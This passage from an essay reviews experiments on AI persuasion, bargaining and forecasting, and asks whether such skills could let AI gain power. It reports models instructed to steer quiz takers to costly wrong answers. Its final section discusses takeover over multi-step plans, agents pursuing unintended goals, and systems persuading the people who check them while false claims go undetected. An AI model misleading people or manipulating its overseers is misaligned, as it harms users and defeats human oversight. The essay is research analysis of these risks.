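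Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. The average effect was 9.4 points, so doubling the effect at that rate would take roughly a millionfold increase in computing power. Thorstad expects diminishing returns of this kind.

Later training and instructions made more difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which outsiders believe to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

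The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the first model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second chose the most promising. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI may therefore reach people who can't afford the most capable systems, including some whom the leading developers would refuse to serve.

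The methods that made models more persuasive generally also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to be what made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive.

### AI against expert persuaders

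Earlier research found AI and people about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the available studies and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. It also found that results depended heavily on the model, the subject and the form of the conversation, so the small average could hide some large differences.

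*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and much stronger human opponents. The opponents included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited 87 of the best performers in an online persuasion tournament and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

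The table shows how many points each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved opinions about one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

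Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Within each experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human limits on speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. So its lead seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can produce, rather than from a deeper understanding of people or better arguments.

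This complicates the link between intelligence and influence. The test with the slowed-down AI was the fairer measure of intelligence, and it ended in a tie. But nobody outside a laboratory has to slow an AI down, so its speed would give it an advantage in a real campaign, whether or not speed counts as intelligence.

The result also doesn't fully refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim was about people with simple tools. Hackenburg and colleagues stopped everyone from copying and pasting, to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. A debater who could paste in prepared answers might have narrowed the gap.

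### Persuading people against their interests

People give up nothing by agreeing with a policy, so these results don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The same team came a little closer with an experiment that gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But giving to a good cause isn't clearly against a person's interests, and many of the donors were probably glad to do it.

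Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion that left people worse off. They gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they promoted.

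People got 70% of the quiz answers right when they took it alone, 62% when a human tried to mislead them, and 55% when Claude did. Claude was also slightly better than the humans at steering people to correct answers.

AI persuaded quiz takers to make choices that cost them money more often than paid human persuaders did, though the humans had no special training. The quiz takers also believed they were choosing the right answer, much as a fraud victim believes she is making a good investment. It would be harder to persuade people to do something they knew would harm them, and Liu and colleagues did not attempt it.

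Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank during the quiz. People followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's on the first question, but only about four points more often by the tenth. Quiz takers seemed to grow suspicious after recognising bad advice from Claude. If they stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 61% of the time from then on, instead of 73%. They showed no such change towards human persuaders.

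A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than the humans at misleading people but did not clearly beat them overall. Liu and colleagues compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment, so this result is less reliable than the one for Claude.

Claude's messages were about five times as long as the humans' and used far more difficult words. Simonton theorizes that very clever leaders lose influence because their followers can't understand them, so Claude's style should have made it less persuasive. People still complied with Claude more than with the humans, which suggests that this obstacle may not limit AI much.

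Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion still stands if read literally, because neither team tested AI against trained persuaders at getting people to harm themselves. But their reason for it, that trained people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can do, now looks weak because AI moved opinions much further than champion debaters did.

### How much influence persuasion brings

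Most of the effect wears off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, in most cases about ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers found no effect on a new decision to donate.

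An AI system can make up for this by talking to people again, and to far more of them. If it moved each listener one and a half times as far as a canvasser does and reached a thousand times as many listeners, nearly all of its extra influence would come from reaching more people. But few voters would give a campaign as much time as the participants did, who were paid to take part and whose conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes.

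The systems in these experiments argued for whatever position the researchers gave them and gained nothing for themselves. In the cases Hackenburg and colleagues consider, the influence would go to the people who use or develop the systems. It could go to the organisations that can afford the best systems, or to the developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion might instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

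### Bargaining

Anthropic tested bargaining in December 2025 by letting its models trade on behalf of 69 of its employees. According to *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them in an online market for a week with a budget of $100 per employee. The employees could not intervene. In the version of the market that was real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods.

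The company secretly ran three more versions of the same market. In two of the four, every employee had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Because the same people offered the same goods each time, the researchers could see what difference the model made.

Employees with Opus made about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was only about $20, so the advantage was about 12 or 13% of the price. The same broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

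Instructions mattered much less than the choice of model. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. The tough instructions had no clear effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. In persuasion, by contrast, instructions and later training made more difference than model size.

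The people who did worse hardly noticed. Employees rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

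This was one small trial among colleagues who volunteered, and Anthropic calls it a pilot. It gives clearer evidence than the persuasion experiments that a more capable system achieves more of its goals, because the two models did the same job under the same conditions. The money went to the employees, though. One agent bought itself a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, but only because its user had told it to choose a present for itself.

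The trial also suggests that people with an equally good agent may be fairly safe from other people's agents. Sellers with Opus got an average of $24.18 from buyers with Haiku but only $18.63 from buyers with Opus. Zuckerberg hopes to provide this protection by giving everyone superintelligence. But people with a weaker agent may not notice that they are losing out, and so won't complain.

### Forecasting

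*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, is the most recent comparison of AI systems with expert forecasters. It covers a contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, which are automated forecasters built on AI models. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time.

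The bots have quickly closed most of the gap with the professionals, losing by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 1.25 in the spring of 2026. In the summer's individual rankings, people still took the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Weaker bots were still far behind, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question below the professionals.

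More capable models generally forecast better. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.2², or 0.04, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. According to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a leading model from October 2024 scored 0.117 and one from a year later scored 0.102. *Superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, were still ahead by 0.017, or about one more year of progress at that rate.

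The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. These questions often require judgement about events with no close precedent.

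Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, although the company has an obvious interest in the matter. The superforecasters never answered the questions that the newest systems did, so the institute estimated how they would have scored, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus contest doesn't have this weakness, because its professionals and bots competed in the same season.

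Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held up so far. AI has roughly matched trained people but has not clearly passed them. Some evidence also supports the limit they describe. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) analyzed ForecastBench questions for which forecasters could see the current market price, which is itself a kind of collective forecast. As of August, no forecaster had reliably improved on that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Perhaps the price already reflected nearly everything anyone could know.

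However, we would expect a draw both if AI had reached a ceiling and if it were passing people as it improved. Alexander's test is whether AI stays at the level of the best people. If it does, there may be something special about that level. If it goes far beyond them, it may do the same in other skills. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

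### What good forecasts are worth

AI can forecast much faster and more cheaply than people, even if it is no more accurate. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes, and estimates that a team of superforecasters would need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that makes such systems, and a year earlier he had argued that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

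Speed can help an AI system profit from its forecasts. The founder of one company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes him, and suggests that the system profited partly by finding and betting on hundreds of small mispricings a week, more than any person could keep up with. But the founder did not expect to repeat this, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and others were now competing for the rest. The size of the market limited the system's profits, and would have limited those of a more intelligent system too.

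A good forecast brings influence only if somebody acts on it. Alexander asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. His movement has recently put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, and he did not give up on the idea. He argued that the question was too unusual for these systems to forecast well, but admitted that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

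He may be right about the treaty. Either way, the systems could advise but not decide, much like Einstein when he wrote to Roosevelt. If ministers came to follow such forecasts routinely, the systems would have real authority.

### Short tests and obedient systems

All these tasks were short, and most were separate from one another. To take power, a system would have to combine persuasion, bargaining and forecasting over months, while people tried to stop it. A system that succeeded at each step of a 30-step plan 95% of the time would complete the whole plan only about 21% of the time, unless it could recover from its mistakes.

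The participants had also agreed to take part, and nobody was working against the AI. In the persuasion experiments, people heard one side of the argument from a stranger. In an election they would also hear the other side, perhaps from an equally persuasive system, and they would hear from friends they trusted. They could also refuse to talk to the AI. These are good reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. But people can be influenced without agreeing to it, as happens when they fall for fraudulent emails.

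The AI systems that persuaded and bargained were following instructions too, so the results help test LeCun's defence about ability but offer little evidence on his defence about motive. A system pursuing a goal its users had not intended, as some agents did in 2026, could still use the same skills. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a system could use persuasion on the people responsible for checking it.

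The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether participants thought it had lied or made things up, so they would have been poor at checking its answers. This weakens the reply that managers can control a more capable system because checking an answer is easier than finding one. The quiz takers who learned to distrust Claude did so after questions on which they were already confident of the right answer, and the supervisors of a superhuman AI system would have few such questions.
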